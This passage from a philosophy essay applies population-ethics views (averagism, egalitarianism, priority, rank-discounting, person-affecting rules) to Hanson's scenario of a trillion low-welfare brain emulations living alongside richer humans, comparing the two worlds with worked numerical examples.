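This helps the mixed world because the em era is so short by the calendar that the ems would lower only a couple of yearly averages, by about 75 each. If the ten billion humans who get richer were born evenly over the previous 80 years, each of those 80 yearly averages would rise by 10. The gain is 800 and the loss is about 150, so the mixed world is better.

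But Grill also suggests smoothing the yearly averages over 31 years, so that an occasional year without births doesn't count as worthless. The ems then affect about 32 yearly averages instead of two. This lowers the total by around 2,400, making the mixed world worse. Both calculations ignore Grill's proposal to value existing people separately, and whatever comes after the ems. It is odd that the ranking depends on an adjustment meant for years without births.

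Tarsney and colleagues think any view of this kind has a worse problem. Suppose one year's births are two people at levels 21 and 31, and the next year's is one person at 11. The yearly averages are 26 and 11, for a total of 37. If everyone's welfare were 1 lower and the middle person were born a year later, the averages would be 30 and 15, for a total of 45. All three people would be worse off, but the total would be higher because moving the middle person raises both years' averages.

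They also doubt that being born at the same time makes two lives relevant to each other. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child had no more reason to consider the Egyptians than we have, even though some of them were her contemporaries. Humans and ems, by contrast, deal with each other all the time. If an average should cover only people with some real connection to one another, it should probably cover both groups in the mixed world, which makes the average 5.84 again.

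### What counts as one life

An em's life is harder to count than a human's because most ems are temporary copies. When an em makes a copy to work for one day, we could count the copy as having a very short life of its own, or count its day as part of the life of the em it came from. This choice changes the answer on the average view but not on the total view.

Changing how we count the ems' lives changes nobody's experience and leaves their total welfare at 5,000 billion units, but it can change which world has the higher average. If we count a thousand times as many lives, each a thousandth as long, the mixed world's average falls to about 0.006. If we instead count each em and its temporary copies as one life, there are fewer lives with more welfare in each. The average passes 80, making the mixed world better, once there are fewer than about 64 billion of these longer lives, or roughly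 sixteen of the original ems to each.

Average views varied in how they treat time before anyone applied them to ems. In *Average Utilitarianisms*, Hurka (1982) distinguishes six of them, depending on whether we add or average across people, whether we add or average across times, and whether we start with people or times. The usual version adds up the happiness in each life and then averages across lives. Another takes the average happiness of everyone alive at each moment and then adds up those averages.

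These two often agree for humans but can differ greatly for fast ems. Hanson expects many ems to run at a thousand times human speed. Suppose all trillion ems do, and that the welfare levels in the example describe how good each year of experience is. In one calendar year, each em then gets 5,000 units and each human gets 90. The average per person for that year is about 4,950, compared with 80 in the human-only world.

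Hurka objects that if we average over the people alive at each moment, as this version does, we can raise the average by killing anyone whose future is below it, however good that future is. In his example, almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units a year and one person enjoys only 900, and the theory requires us to kill that person. In the mixed world, oddly, the humans would be the people below the average.

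We could avoid both problems by averaging over years of experience, so that each year counts once, whoever lives it and however fast. It then doesn't matter whether a day of work belongs to a copy or to the original. In one calendar year the mixed world would contain ten billion human years at 90 and a thousand trillion em years at 5. The average is about 5.0, because humans live only one of every hundred thousand of those years. This seems the least arbitrary way to average over minds that run at different speeds, and it makes the mixed world worse.

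At the other extreme, we could count each clan as one person. Hanson expects about a thousand clans to earn most of the wages. If we simplify and put every em in one of them, and say that each clan is a single person at level 5, the mixed world has ten billion humans at 90 and only a thousand other people. Its average is 90 to the nearest whole number, and it is better than the human-only world. (If we added up the welfare of all the copies in each clan instead, the average would be about 590.)

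| What we average over | Human-only world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the example | 80 | 5.84 |
| Those lives and 110 billion past ones at level 3 | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| Years of experience, with fast ems | 80 | 5.0 |
| People in one calendar year, with fast ems | 80 | 4,950 |
| People, with each clan as one person at level 5 | 80 | 90 |

The result for clans shouldn't reassure anyone who worries about ems. The mixed world does well when we count by clan because that method gives a trillion ems almost no weight. To justify the method, we would need a reason to think that a billion copies of someone matter about as much as one.

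### Whether copies add anything

The physicist Adrian Kent looks for such a reason in *Replication Ethics* (2019). He imagines that we can scan the brains of several dying 21-year-olds and emulate the rest of their lives. We can emulate N different people, or emulate one of them, Alice, living exactly the same life N times. Each emulation runs in an isolated computer with its own simulated surroundings, affects nothing outside it, and never learns of the others. The lives would be equally good, and the only reason to run any of them is that such a life is worth having.

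If each emulated life has value V, N copies of Alice are worth N times V, just as N different people would be. Making one scan and copying it would probably be cheaper than scanning many people, so on this view we should fill our computers with Alices. Kent finds this hard to accept and describes two alternatives. Replication futility is the view that running Alice's life again adds nothing. Replication inferiority is the weaker view that N runs of Alice's life are worth less than the lives of N different people.

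The best argument for futility comes from a theory of consciousness. If conscious experience depends only on what information a system processes, and not on what it is made of or where it is, then running the same process twice might produce one experience instead of two. Kent adds that it is hard to say how many times a computer is running a process. If we split every wire in its circuits down the middle, we could describe it as two computers doing the same thing side by side.

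He relies more on intuition to argue for inferiority. Creating a universe with a billion identical Alices seems to him less good than creating one with a billion different people. It may also seem unfair to give Alice N lives when N people could each have had one.

None of this applies directly to Hanson's ems, who aren't isolated and don't repeat each other's lives. Two copies of a contract lawyer read different contracts and talk to different clients. Even if we accept futility for exact copies, these two have different experiences.

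Kent tries to extend the argument to copies that are only nearly the same. Briefly changing the shade of one pixel in an emulation's visual field could hardly turn a worthless copy into a valuable one, so if exact copies add nothing, very similar ones must add very little. Kent offers no measure of similarity and is wary of looking for one, because people could use it to argue that members of some group they dislike are all much the same. He thinks we might reasonably treat any two humans alive today as different enough that the argument doesn't apply to them.

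Two em lawyers who do different work all day seem closer to two humans than to two runs of Alice. Copies that each last an hour and handle almost identical routine queries might be more like repeated runs of Alice, and Hanson's economy could contain many of them.

Discounting copies helps the mixed world on the average view, because their lives pull the average down, but it removes most of the mixed world's lead on the total view. Some of that lead remains because the humans are still better off than they would have been without ems.

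A strict averagist also needs the argument about consciousness, because the intuition about variety isn't enough. Grill remarks that if we value unique lives more than exact copies, we must value something besides welfare.

### The Sadistic Conclusion

Suppose that instead of a trillion ems at level 5, the mixed world had one billion ems in torment, at level −100, with the humans still at 90. The average would be about 72.7. That is lower than the human-only world's 80, so an averagist would rather have no ems at all. But it is far higher than 5.84, the average with a trillion ems at level 5, so the averagist must rank the world with a billion tormented ems above that one. That second ranking holds for any number of tormented ems up to nearly eight billion.

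This is an instance of what Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than to add people whose lives are. It can arise even with small numbers. Tarsney and colleagues start with ten people at level 10. Adding one person at −1 leaves an average of 9, while adding two people at 1 leaves an average of 8.5. On the average view, adding a life makes the world worse whenever that life is below the average, even if it is good for the person who lives it, and adding enough lives slightly below the average can be worse than adding one terrible life.

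Many philosophers consider this a decisive objection, and Grill concedes that it is serious. It is one reason for averaging only lives worth living and counting lives of suffering separately. We can then say that a billion ems in torment are much worse than a trillion at level 5.

This still leaves the averagist with a comparison that is nearly as hard to accept. A world of ten billion humans at level 6 and no ems has a higher average than the mixed world, so it is better on the average view. Yet every human in it is worse off by 84 than in the mixed world, a trillion ems never exist, and nobody is better off. Neither world contains suffering, so separating out lives of suffering doesn't help.

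### Repugnant additions

Philosophers who accept these results often do so because averaging avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. No number of lives barely worth living can have a higher average than ten billion excellent ones. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that this advantage depends on stating the conclusion in the usual way, as a comparison between two whole populations with nobody in common. Real choices are always about what to add to the people who exist anyway, including everyone who has died.

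When there are such people, an average view can favor adding lives barely worth living over adding good ones. In one of their examples, ten people live at −10 whatever we do, and we can add either ten people at level 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth of a unit. Adding the ten good lives raises the average to −0.5. Adding the 10,000 raises it to about −0.01, because the suffering is averaged over far more people. The average view therefore ranks adding the 10,000 higher, while the total view ranks adding the ten good lives higher.

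The same thing can happen with ems, even if nobody suffers. Suppose that 180 billion background lives have an average welfare of zero, and that we can add either ten billion humans at level 80 or a trillion ems at level 5. Adding the ems gives the higher overall average, even though the average without the background lives would be 80 for the humans and 5 for the ems.

Spears and Budolfson prove a more general result about any ranking that ignores who is who and meets two further conditions. First, a fixed group of people must affect the overall assessment less and less as the number of other people grows. The second condition can be as weak as ranking a population where everyone has the same good life above one where everyone has the same life not worth living. Every such ranking will sometimes favor adding a huge number of lives barely worth living, *together with* any number of terrible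 ones, over adding excellent lives. Total and average views both meet the conditions. Some critical-level views and views that give extra weight to the worst off don't, but Spears and Budolfson show that these have a closely related implication, in which tiny benefits go partly to people who already exist.

They argue that if every plausible ranking has repugnant implications somewhere, such implications can't be a good reason to reject any ranking, including the average view. They conclude that population ethics should stop treating the Repugnant Conclusion as something a theory has to avoid.

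An averagist could reply that Parfit's conclusion is about what would make a whole world better, while a repugnant addition depends on other people having poor lives. It may seem less absurd to dilute a bad situation than to replace a wonderful world with a drab one. But the ten people at −10 are just as badly off after the dilution as before. Tarsney and Thomas think repugnant additions are nearly as counterintuitive as the original conclusion. They add that with a large background population above zero, average views also imply that adding people with lives worth living can be worse than adding people with terrible ones. A total view has only the repugnant implication, so an averagist who hoped to avoid it may end up with both.

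## Egalitarian views: the verdict depends on what is wrong with inequality

In the worked example, everyone in the human-only world is equally well off, whereas the mixed world has humans at level 90 beside ems at level 5. Egalitarians need not all prefer the human-only world, because the term "egalitarian" covers several different views. One view that people often group with these favors the mixed world even more strongly than the total view does.

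In *Inequality*, the philosopher Larry Temkin (2001) uses "egalitarian" only for people who care how someone fares relative to others, and not only how well that person fares. He thinks it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, because it is unfair. If he gives Andrea one piece of candy and Rebecca two, Andrea will immediately object that this is unfair.

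An egalitarian can object to inequality without envying those who have more. A modern egalitarian can condemn the gap between an ancient clan leader and his servants while knowing that she is far better off than the leader was. Ems could therefore be unfairly worse off than the humans even if they mostly meet other ems and never think about the humans' wealth.

Temkin thinks that deserved inequalities are not bad at all. A criminal who could have lived as well as anyone, but freely chose crime, has no complaint about being worse off in prison. By Temkin's test, the ems' disadvantage is undeserved. Each copy remembers agreeing to be copied, but that was a choice between a life at a low wage and no extra life, and living as well as the humans do was not an option.

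### Does inequality make A+ worse than A?

The extra people in Parfit's A+ are also worse off through no fault of their own, so A+ is worse than A in one respect under Temkin's principle. But A+ isn't necessarily worse overall, because Temkin thinks egalitarians should care about things besides equality.

One reader of Hanson's blog argued that A+ need not be better than A, because A+ has a lower average and less equality. The mixed world has the same two defects compared with the human-only one. But Parfit claimed only that A+ is *not worse* than A. Refuting him would require showing that these defects are serious enough to make it a pity that the extra people ever lived.

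In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit accepted that the inequality in A+ is a bad feature. He nevertheless held that inequality which arises by mere addition "does not make the outcome worse". It is puzzling how a bad feature could fail to make an outcome worse, and the philosopher Jonathan Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, distinguishes several ways to make sense of it. Two of them matter most for ems:

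- The badness of an inequality might depend on how it came about. An inequality that arose only because extra people came into existence, at no cost to anyone, might be harmless.
- It might depend on the alternative. If the worse-off people would otherwise not have existed, we can ignore the inequality. If they would otherwise have been better off, it counts.

Parfit later gave up the first idea, writing in a footnote to his 1996 article that he should not have claimed that the badness of the inequality in A+ could depend on its origin. The idea would have done little to defend the mixed world anyway, because that world's inequality does not arise from mere addition.

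The second idea does help the case for the mixed world. The ems don't exist in the human-only world, so on this view their poverty relative to humans is no reason to prefer that world. But the idea has a serious drawback, as Temkin (1987) shows in *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox*. If whether an inequality counts depends on which alternative a world is compared with, "better than" may not be transitive.

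The problem appears when we return to the equal world, in which every human and every em lives at level 6. The equal world is better than the mixed world, and on this view the mixed world is better than the human-only world, because the humans gain and we ignore the inequality. Yet many people think the human-only world is better than the equal one. If all three judgements are right, each world is better than one of the others and worse than the third, so we cannot rank them.

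Temkin doesn't insist that we accept this. According to a review of his book *Rethinking the Good*, he argues that we have to give up something that seems obvious, which might be transitivity or another deeply held principle.

Dancy thinks transitivity is safer than Temkin suggests. Many of Temkin's arguments rely on how a situation came about or on who is in it. Those are facts about the situation itself, so they can affect its value without making that value depend on what it is compared with. But Dancy finds one case in which the available alternatives plausibly affect value. The explorer Wilfred Thesiger crossed Arabia's Empty Quarter by camel, at great risk, and wrote that his journey would have been a stunt if he could have gone by car.

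The ems' low standard of living could be a similar case. It may seem acceptable if the only alternative is that they never exist, but shameful if somebody could have paid them more. If so, we can't learn from comparing the mixed world with the human-only world how the mixed world ranks once there is a third option. Dancy makes the general point that a ranking of this kind can only record past comparisons and cannot guide new ones.

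### How unequal is the mixed world?

People who agree that inequality is bad can still disagree about how much of it the mixed world contains. Arrhenius (2013), in *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change*, points out that economists developed the standard measures of inequality by comparing populations of the same size. When the sizes differ, the measures can rank the same populations differently.

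The gap between the best-off and worst-off groups is 85 points, nearly as large as the welfare of the best-off people. But the Gini coefficient, the most familiar measure of inequality, is only about 0.14. It is half the average difference in welfare between two people picked at random, divided by average welfare, so 0 means perfect equality and values close to 1 mean that one person has nearly everything. With only two groups, it equals the better-off group's share of total welfare minus its share of the population. In the mixed world, humans have about 15% of the welfare and are about 1% of the population.

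Nearly everyone is an em, so two people picked at random have a 98% chance of living at the same level.

The table adds a larger version of the mixed world, with ten trillion ems at level 5 instead of one trillion.

| Measure of inequality | Human-only world | Mixed world | Mixed world with ten times as many ems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best off and worst off | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Number of unequal pairs | 0 | 10 billion trillion | 100 billion trillion |
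| Share of pairs that are unequal | 0% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Average gap per pair | 0 | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The human-only world is the most equal on all five measures, but adding more ems affects the measures differently. The gap stays the same, the number of unequal pairs rises tenfold, and the other three measures fall by nearly nine-tenths. Someone who worries about inequality could therefore think that nine trillion more poor ems would make things far worse, far better, or no different, depending on the measure.

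Parfit's view is consistent with the measures that fall. In his second argument, the better-off people are a fraction of one per cent of the population in Alpha and half of it in A+. Parfit thinks a half-and-half split is the worse kind of inequality, and concludes that the inequality in Alpha is no worse overall, even though the gap there is slightly larger. Humans are a similarly tiny share of the mixed world. But his comparison starts from A+, which is already unequal, while ours starts from a human-only world that is perfectly equal.

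We assumed that perfect equality when we set up the example, and no real human population has it. Suppose instead that half the humans in the human-only world live at 105 and half at 55, so that their average is still 80, and that every human gains 10 points when ems arrive. The Gini coefficient is now about 0.16 in the human-only world and still about 0.14 in the mixed world. The average gap per pair is 25 points without ems and 1.7 with them. By these measures, the arrival of a trillion poor workers makes the world more equal, although every human is at least 60 points better off than every em.

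That result is hard to accept as an account of what bothers people about the mixed world. A measure that falls as the poor outnumber the rich by a wider margin reflects how typical it is to be poor, not whether the poor have grounds for complaint.

The choice of measure also affects how much weight we must give equality for it to outweigh the mixed world's larger total. If we multiply each world's total by one minus its Gini coefficient, the mixed world keeps about 86% of its 5,900 billion units, and its adjusted total is still more than six times that of the human-only world. Temkin has discussed a different approach, in which everyone below the best-off level has a complaint and the complaints add up. If the size of a complaint is the distance to the top, the ems' complaints total 85,000 billion points, while the mixed world's lead in total welfare is 5,100 billion units. The human-only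 world is then better if a point of complaint matters more than about 6% as much as a unit of welfare.

### Counting equality as a good

The Gini coefficient falls as ems multiply because it takes account of equal pairs of people as well as unequal ones. Arrhenius and Mosquera's *Positive Egalitarianism Reconsidered* separates two views that the coefficient combines. According to negative egalitarianism, each unequal relation between two people makes a population worse, larger gaps are worse, and equal relations have no value. According to positive egalitarianism, unequal relations are bad in the same way, but each equal relation also makes the population better.

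One of Arrhenius and Mosquera's cases is a small version of the mixed world. It starts with two people, at levels 10 and 20, and adds 998 more at 10. The number of unequal pairs rises from 1 to 999, so a negative egalitarian must say that the outcome is worse for equality. But the number of equal pairs rises from none to 498,501, and a positive egalitarian can say that this gain outweighs the loss. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.17 to 0.001. Arrhenius and Mosquera conclude that the coefficient belongs with the positive views, although economists often take it to measure only inequality.

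Positive egalitarianism doesn't by itself determine which population is better, because it leaves open how to weigh equal relations against unequal ones. In our example, the human-only world has 50 million trillion equal pairs and no unequal ones. The mixed world has ten thousand times as many equal pairs, and about 50 of them for each unequal pair. If one equal relation is at least as good as a gap of 1.7 points is bad, the mixed world is better even for someone who cares only about equality.

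The number of ems matters more here than their welfare. Doubling the number of ems doubles the number of unequal pairs but roughly quadruples the number of equal ones. Whatever fixed weights we give the two kinds of pair, the equal pairs will outweigh the unequal ones if there are enough equally poor ems.

The philosopher Shlomi Segall objects to this kind of reasoning. He thinks that when a lone person is worse off than many others, equality among those others does not make that person's position any less bad. Arrhenius and Mosquera reply that they never claimed it did. In their view, the inequality is just as bad as before, but something good may outweigh it. Segall also thinks the lone person's isolation makes things worse. That would be less of a worry for an em, who is worse off than ten billion humans but level with a trillion other ems.

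Another worry about positive egalitarianism is that hardly any two people are exactly equally well off, so the equality it values would almost never exist. Arrhenius and Mosquera suggest counting rough equality too. Welfare levels of 9 and 10 might be close enough to have some positive value, 8 and 10 might be neutral, and 5 and 10 might be bad. This adjustment matters less for ems than for humans, because copies of one lawyer who start the day with the same memories, earn the same wage and run on the same hardware could be about as equal as two people can be.

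But this also makes the view look strange. Arrhenius and Mosquera consider the complaint that positive egalitarians favor "making equal people instead of making people equal", and an economy that copies workers would make trillions of equal people. In *Why We Should be Negative about Positive Egalitarianism*, Segall objects that the view gives us a reason to create people whose lives are equally horrible. A trillion ems at welfare −5 would have as many equal relations as a trillion at 5. Segall also objects that the view ranks a huge, equal population with low welfare above a smaller equal one whose members are very well off.

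Arrhenius and Mosquera accept that there may be some reason to create equally miserable people, as long as their misery is a much stronger reason not to. To answer the second objection, they suggest that the value of equality can depend on how well off the equals are. Equal relations at a low level could then add value only up to some limit, however many there were. If we set this limit low enough, the equality among a trillion ems at level 5 couldn't make up for their inequality with the humans, and a positive egalitarian would prefer the human-only world after all. But the answer then depends on where we set the limit, and we would probably set it to get the answer we wanted.

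### Priority for the worse off

Many people who call themselves egalitarians want to help those who are badly off and don't object to inequality itself. Their concern fits the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of what anyone else has. An em at level 5 has the same claim to help whether its neighbors are rich humans or other ems.

A simple version adds up the square root of each person's welfare instead of the welfare itself. The square root of 80 is about 8.9 and the square root of 5 is about 2.2, so an em's life at level 5 counts a quarter as much as a human life at level 80. On the total view, it counts only a sixteenth as much.

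| View | Human-only world (billions) | Mixed world (billions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 800 | 5,900 | 7.4 |
| Priority view, with square roots | 89 | 2,331 | 26 |

So concern for the worse off makes the mixed world look better, as long as we add up value over everyone. It also means that fewer ems are needed to reach the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, 160 billion ems at level 5 are as good as the whole human-only world, but on this priority view 40 billion are enough.

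This may seem perverse, because the priority view was meant to favor helping the badly off, but here it favors creating more of them. A prioritarian (someone who holds the priority view) could reply that creating an em doesn't raise anyone from level 0 to level 5, since nobody was at level 0. But if creating ems doesn't benefit them, only the humans' gain counts, and the mixed world is still slightly better. A prioritarian could reach the opposite result by averaging the square roots instead of adding them, which gives the human-only world a score of 8.9 and the mixed world 2.3. Whether we add or average matters much more here than whether we give priority to the worse off.

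Under John Rawls's maximin principle, we consider only the worst-off group and try to make it as well off as possible. The worst-off people are at 80 in the human-only world and at 5 in the mixed world. If we apply maximin to populations of different sizes, the mixed world is therefore worse, however many ems there are and however rich the humans become.

Temkin points out that maximin isn't egalitarian in his sense, because it permits huge increases in inequality for a tiny gain to the people at the bottom. If ems lived at 81 and humans at a million, maximin would favor the mixed world.

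Parfit has a more serious objection to using maximin here. The level of the worst-off group could be higher in two ways. Its members might have had better lives, which is the case Rawls discusses, or they might never have existed, so that a better-off group would have been the worst off. Parfit thinks that only the first has any moral merit. If the second did too, it would be better still if the next-worst group had never existed either, and so on up. It might then be best if only the best-off nation, perhaps the Norwegians, had children in future. The human-only world raises the level of the worst off in the second way, by having no ems rather than by giving them better lives.

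The same reasoning can justify getting rid of nearly everyone. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, compares the worst-off people first, then the next worst off if there is a tie. Asheim and Zuber (2014) show in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* that, on one version of leximin, any population is worse than a single person who is better off than the population's worst-off member. On that version, one human alone at level 6 would be better than the whole mixed world, and one human alone at 81 would be better than ten billion at 80.

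### Giving people weight by rank

Asheim and Zuber propose a view between these extremes. Their interest comes from climate policy, which affects both how many people will live and how well off they will be. They give people less weight the better off they are compared with everyone else, rather than the later they live, as economists often do.

To apply their formula, we line everyone up from worst off to best off. The person at rank *r* has welfare x₍ᵣ₎, and the value of the population is

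the sum, over all ranks, of βʳ × (u(x₍ᵣ₎) − u(c)).

Here β is between 0 and 1, so each person's weight is a fixed fraction of the weight of the person one rank below. The function u converts welfare into moral value and can give extra priority to the badly off, while c is a critical level. For simplicity, we take u to be welfare itself and set c to zero.

Suppose first that the weights halve with every ten billion people, and count each ten billion as one step. In the human-only world, everyone is on the first step, with weight ½, so the score is 40. In the mixed world, the ems fill the first hundred steps and contribute 5 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …), which is almost exactly 5. The humans are on step 101, where the weight is so close to zero that living at 90,000 instead of 90 would make no practical difference to the score. The human-only world is therefore better, by 40 to 5.

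If the weights fall by only 1% with each step, the mixed world scores far higher than the human-only world, about 346 to 79. The humans contribute about 33 of the 346.

| How fast weights fall per ten billion people | Human-only world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| By half | 40 | 5 |
| By 1% | 79 | 346 |

The ranking changes when the weights fall by about 6% per step. Asheim and Zuber derive their formula from seven general principles, but these don't determine β. As β approaches 1, the view becomes the total or priority view, and as β approaches 0, it becomes leximin. Anyone who uses the view to compare our two worlds has to choose how quickly the weights fall, and that choice comes close to deciding which world is better.

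In its favor, the formula limits the total value of lives at any given level, however many there are. When weights halve at each step, ems at level 5 can never be worth more than 5 in total, so no number of them is as good as the human-only world. The view therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Because a population of only good lives always has a positive score, the view also avoids what Arrhenius calls the Very Sadistic Conclusion, that for any population of terrible lives, some large enough population of good lives is worse.

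Asheim and Zuber, in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, present a choice between two tyrannies: either a single worst-off person can determine the ranking, or enough better-off people can. A discount factor β between 0 and 1 avoids both. But Spears and Budolfson showed that a view can avoid the standard version of the Repugnant Conclusion and still have other repugnant implications.

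The view also violates Parfit's principle about mere addition. Adding an em at level 5 pushes everyone above it up one rank, which reduces the weight of their welfare, and this loss can exceed the value of the em's own life. With steep weights, the mixed world is worse even if the humans gain a lot, so the view also violates the Dominance Addition Condition.

Oddly, the formula's ranking can also depend on population size. It follows from a result Asheim and Zuber prove that, as we replace a population with more and more copies of itself, the weight moves towards the people at the bottom. If weights fall by 1% per ten billion people, the mixed world ranks higher. But if we make both worlds seven times as large, keeping proportions and welfare levels the same, the human-only world ranks higher. It is hard to see why seven mixed worlds should be worse than seven human-only worlds if one mixed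 world is better than one human-only world.

### Levelling down

Suppose the humans in the mixed world fell to the ems' level, from 90 to 5, while no em gained. The inequality would be gone, so anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must call this an improvement in one respect, even though it is better for nobody. This is the levelling-down objection, and many people find it a good reason to prefer the priority view, on which nothing about the change is good.

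Arrhenius and Mosquera are not persuaded by the levelling-down objection. They would find it highly counterintuitive if levelling down were better all things considered, but egalitarians say only that it is better in one respect. Any view on which two things matter has results like this. Someone who cares about both pleasure and pain must admit that a life of agony with one minute of pleasure is good in one respect. Nobody thinks this is a reason to create such a life, or that it discredits the view.

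The reply works for the case of falling to 5, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the human-only world is better *because* it is more equal. If the human-only world replaced the mixed one, every human would lose 10 points, a trillion ems with lives worth living would never exist, and no one would gain. An egalitarian who calls this change better all things considered makes the kind of claim that Arrhenius and Mosquera agree would be hard to believe.

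Maximin and steep rank-discounting avoid the usual objection but are open to this one. Neither counts it as an improvement if the humans become poorer while the ems stay as they are, but both do if the humans become poorer and the ems disappear.

Parfit gives a similar answer to people who think that Alpha's inequality is worse than A+'s. He thinks that, even if they are right, it matters more that everyone in A+ would have been better off in Alpha.

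Parfit's own work contains a good reply. Suppose we use up certain resources now and greatly lower the quality of life in the distant future. Our choice will also affect who is born, so the people who live then would not have existed if we had conserved the resources. As Parfit explains, our choice may then be worse for no one, yet we still have a moral reason not to make it. Conserving the resources could be right even if it left people alive today a little worse off and benefited nobody who would otherwise have lived. So a change that is better for no one may still be an improvement.

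But if we conserve the resources, the people who live in the further future have better lives than those who would have lived in their place. In the human-only world, nobody takes the ems' place, and the humans are worse off than they would have been with ems.

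## Views that give emulations no weight, or weight only above a threshold

Every ranking so far has counted the ems' welfare in some way, but Caplan doubts they have any. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he sums up Hanson's forecast as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that people get richer as their numbers and ideas grow, while Thomas Malthus argued that population growth keeps workers at subsistence. Caplan adds that if robots have no mental states, they don't consume their wages, just as his toaster doesn't eat bread.

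If Caplan is right that emulations are just machinery, the mixed world contains ten billion humans at level 90 and is better than the human-only world by 100 billion units. He ended his Econlib critique of *The Age of Em* by hoping that the age of em comes, although he thinks it astronomically unlikely.

In a later post on Econlib (2016), he explains his doubts. We observe only our own thoughts and feelings and have to infer everyone else's from outward signs, which are unreliable. A diary can contain reports of feelings and a chess program can respond to our moves, yet nobody thinks either is conscious, while a monk who has taken a vow of silence is conscious but gives few signs of it. So an em may act as if it has feelings without having any.

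These examples work against anyone who judges by behavior alone, but the case for em minds also rests on how ems work. An em is supposed to reproduce what happens in a brain, cell by cell, whereas a diary doesn't reproduce the process that gave its author feelings. One of Caplan's readers asked when you would lose consciousness if someone replaced your neurons with emulated ones, one at a time. Another defended him with the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment, in which a billion people in China press buttons to pass signals as neurons do. That could copy all of a brain's activity, but it seems odd to think it would create a mind. Hanson complained on Econlib that Caplan was tying moral value to a particular kind of atom, which he called "bizarrely numerological". They disagree about whether the right pattern of activity is enough for consciousness, whatever it runs on, and the question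 remains unsettled.

Caplan also says on Econlib that if ems are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish". He therefore needs to be very confident that they aren't conscious. Suppose each conscious em would have a welfare of −5. The ems' total would be −5,000 billion units and the humans' gain 100 billion, so the mixed world has the higher expected total only if the chance that ems are conscious is below 2%.

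Hanson and Caplan both rank the mixed world above the human-only one, Hanson mainly because it adds trillions of lives and Caplan only because it is better for the humans. They disagree about a world in which the humans then die out.

| World | Total if ems have no minds (billions) | Total if ems' welfare counts (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 800 | 800 |
| Mixed | 900 | 5,900 |
| Ems alone | 0 | 5,000 |

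Caplan was appalled that Hanson lowered his rating only slightly for human extinction. But in a reply on Econlib, Caplan grants that Hanson's lack of interest in biological humans would make sense if ems were literally conscious. They may therefore disagree more about whether ems are conscious than about values.

### Person-affecting views

Someone can accept that ems are conscious and still think that creating them adds nothing of value. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse *for someone*. These views count making an existing person happier as good for that person, but not creating a happy person, because nobody would have missed out if that person had never existed.

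On the simplest view of this kind, the comparison depends only on the humans' welfare. It rises from 80 to 90 in the example, so the mixed world is better. If it fell to 79 instead, the mixed world would be worse, even if a trillion ems lived at level 1,000.

Most people who find this view attractive still want misery to count. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* proposes a rule that does this. The harm to each person in an outcome is how far their welfare falls below the highest level they could have had in any available outcome, counting nonexistence as zero. The rule is to choose the outcome with the least total harm.

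If our two worlds are the only options, the human-only world contains 100 billion units of harm, because each human could have been 10 units better off. The mixed world contains none if ems are at 5. If they were at −5, it would contain 5,000 billion units of harm, because they could have not existed. Ems at 5 would be harmed only if there were another option in which they had better lives.

The online essay *Repugnance and replacement* examines this kind of case, using Huemer's three worlds. In our version, these are the human-only world, the mixed world and the equal world, where every human and every em lives at level 6. Person-affecting reasoning ranks them in a circle when we compare them two at a time. The mixed world is better than the human-only one because the humans gain. The equal world is better than the mixed one because the same people have more total welfare, and it is shared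 equally. But the human-only world is better than the equal one because the humans are much worse off in the equal world, and existing doesn't count as a benefit to the ems.

To choose among all three, we need a further rule, and the essay surveys several. Under the economist Partha Dasgupta's rule, we first discard any outcome that is worse than another with the same number of people. We then pick the remaining outcome that is best for the people who exist in all the remaining outcomes. Another rule, weak actualism, permits an outcome only if no alternative would be better for the people who exist in it.

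| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only people who exist whatever we choose | Mixed world | Humans do best there |
| Meacham's rule | Human-only world | It does 100 billion of harm, against 1,000 billion in the mixed world and 840 billion in the equal one |
| Dasgupta's two steps | Human-only world | The equal world eliminates the mixed one, and humans then prefer 80 to 6 |
| Weak actualism | Equal world | People in each of the other worlds would do better, taken together, in some alternative |

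Weak actualism therefore leads us from ten billion people at level 80 to a trillion at level 6, which is close to the Repugnant Conclusion. It does so without the premise that creating people is good in itself, because the interests of all trillion ems count in full in any outcome where they exist.

*Repugnance and replacement* tentatively favors something like Dasgupta's view. If the ems existed, it would be unkind of the humans to keep the mixed world when they could have the equal one. Humans who foresee this can decline to create ems, which hurts only themselves and leaves no ems to object. But the first step of Dasgupta's procedure is fragile, because it compares only populations of the same size. If the equal world had one extra em, it would no longer eliminate the mixed world, which would then win.

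Under Meacham's rule, if each em's life could have been even slightly more than 0.1 better, the mixed world involves more harm than the human-only one, although every human gains and every em has a life worth living. The essay calls this implausibly antinatalist, because the rule can count against creating people whose lives contain nothing bad merely because those lives could have been better still.

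Some of these views can also favor replacing humans altogether. The essay describes three outcomes. In the first, eight billion existing humans and a trillion future ones all live at level 1,000. In the second, the same humans all live at 2,000, and ten trillion artificial minds serve them at level 1, much as in the mixed world. In the third, the existing humans die early, at level 10, no more are born, and eleven trillion artificial minds live at 10,000.

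Views that consider only the people who already exist, or will exist whatever we do, favor the second outcome. Dasgupta's view, in the version the essay prefers, favors the first. Most of the others favor the third, partly because many of them let an artificial mind take the place of a future human in comparing outcomes. A trillion places then go to minds that are each 9,000 units better off than the humans who would fill those places in the first outcome. That is a gain of 9,000 trillion units, while the existing humans lose about 8 trillion. Ems at subsistence are worse off than humans, so this argument for replacement wouldn't apply to them unless their lives became much better.

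### Critical levels

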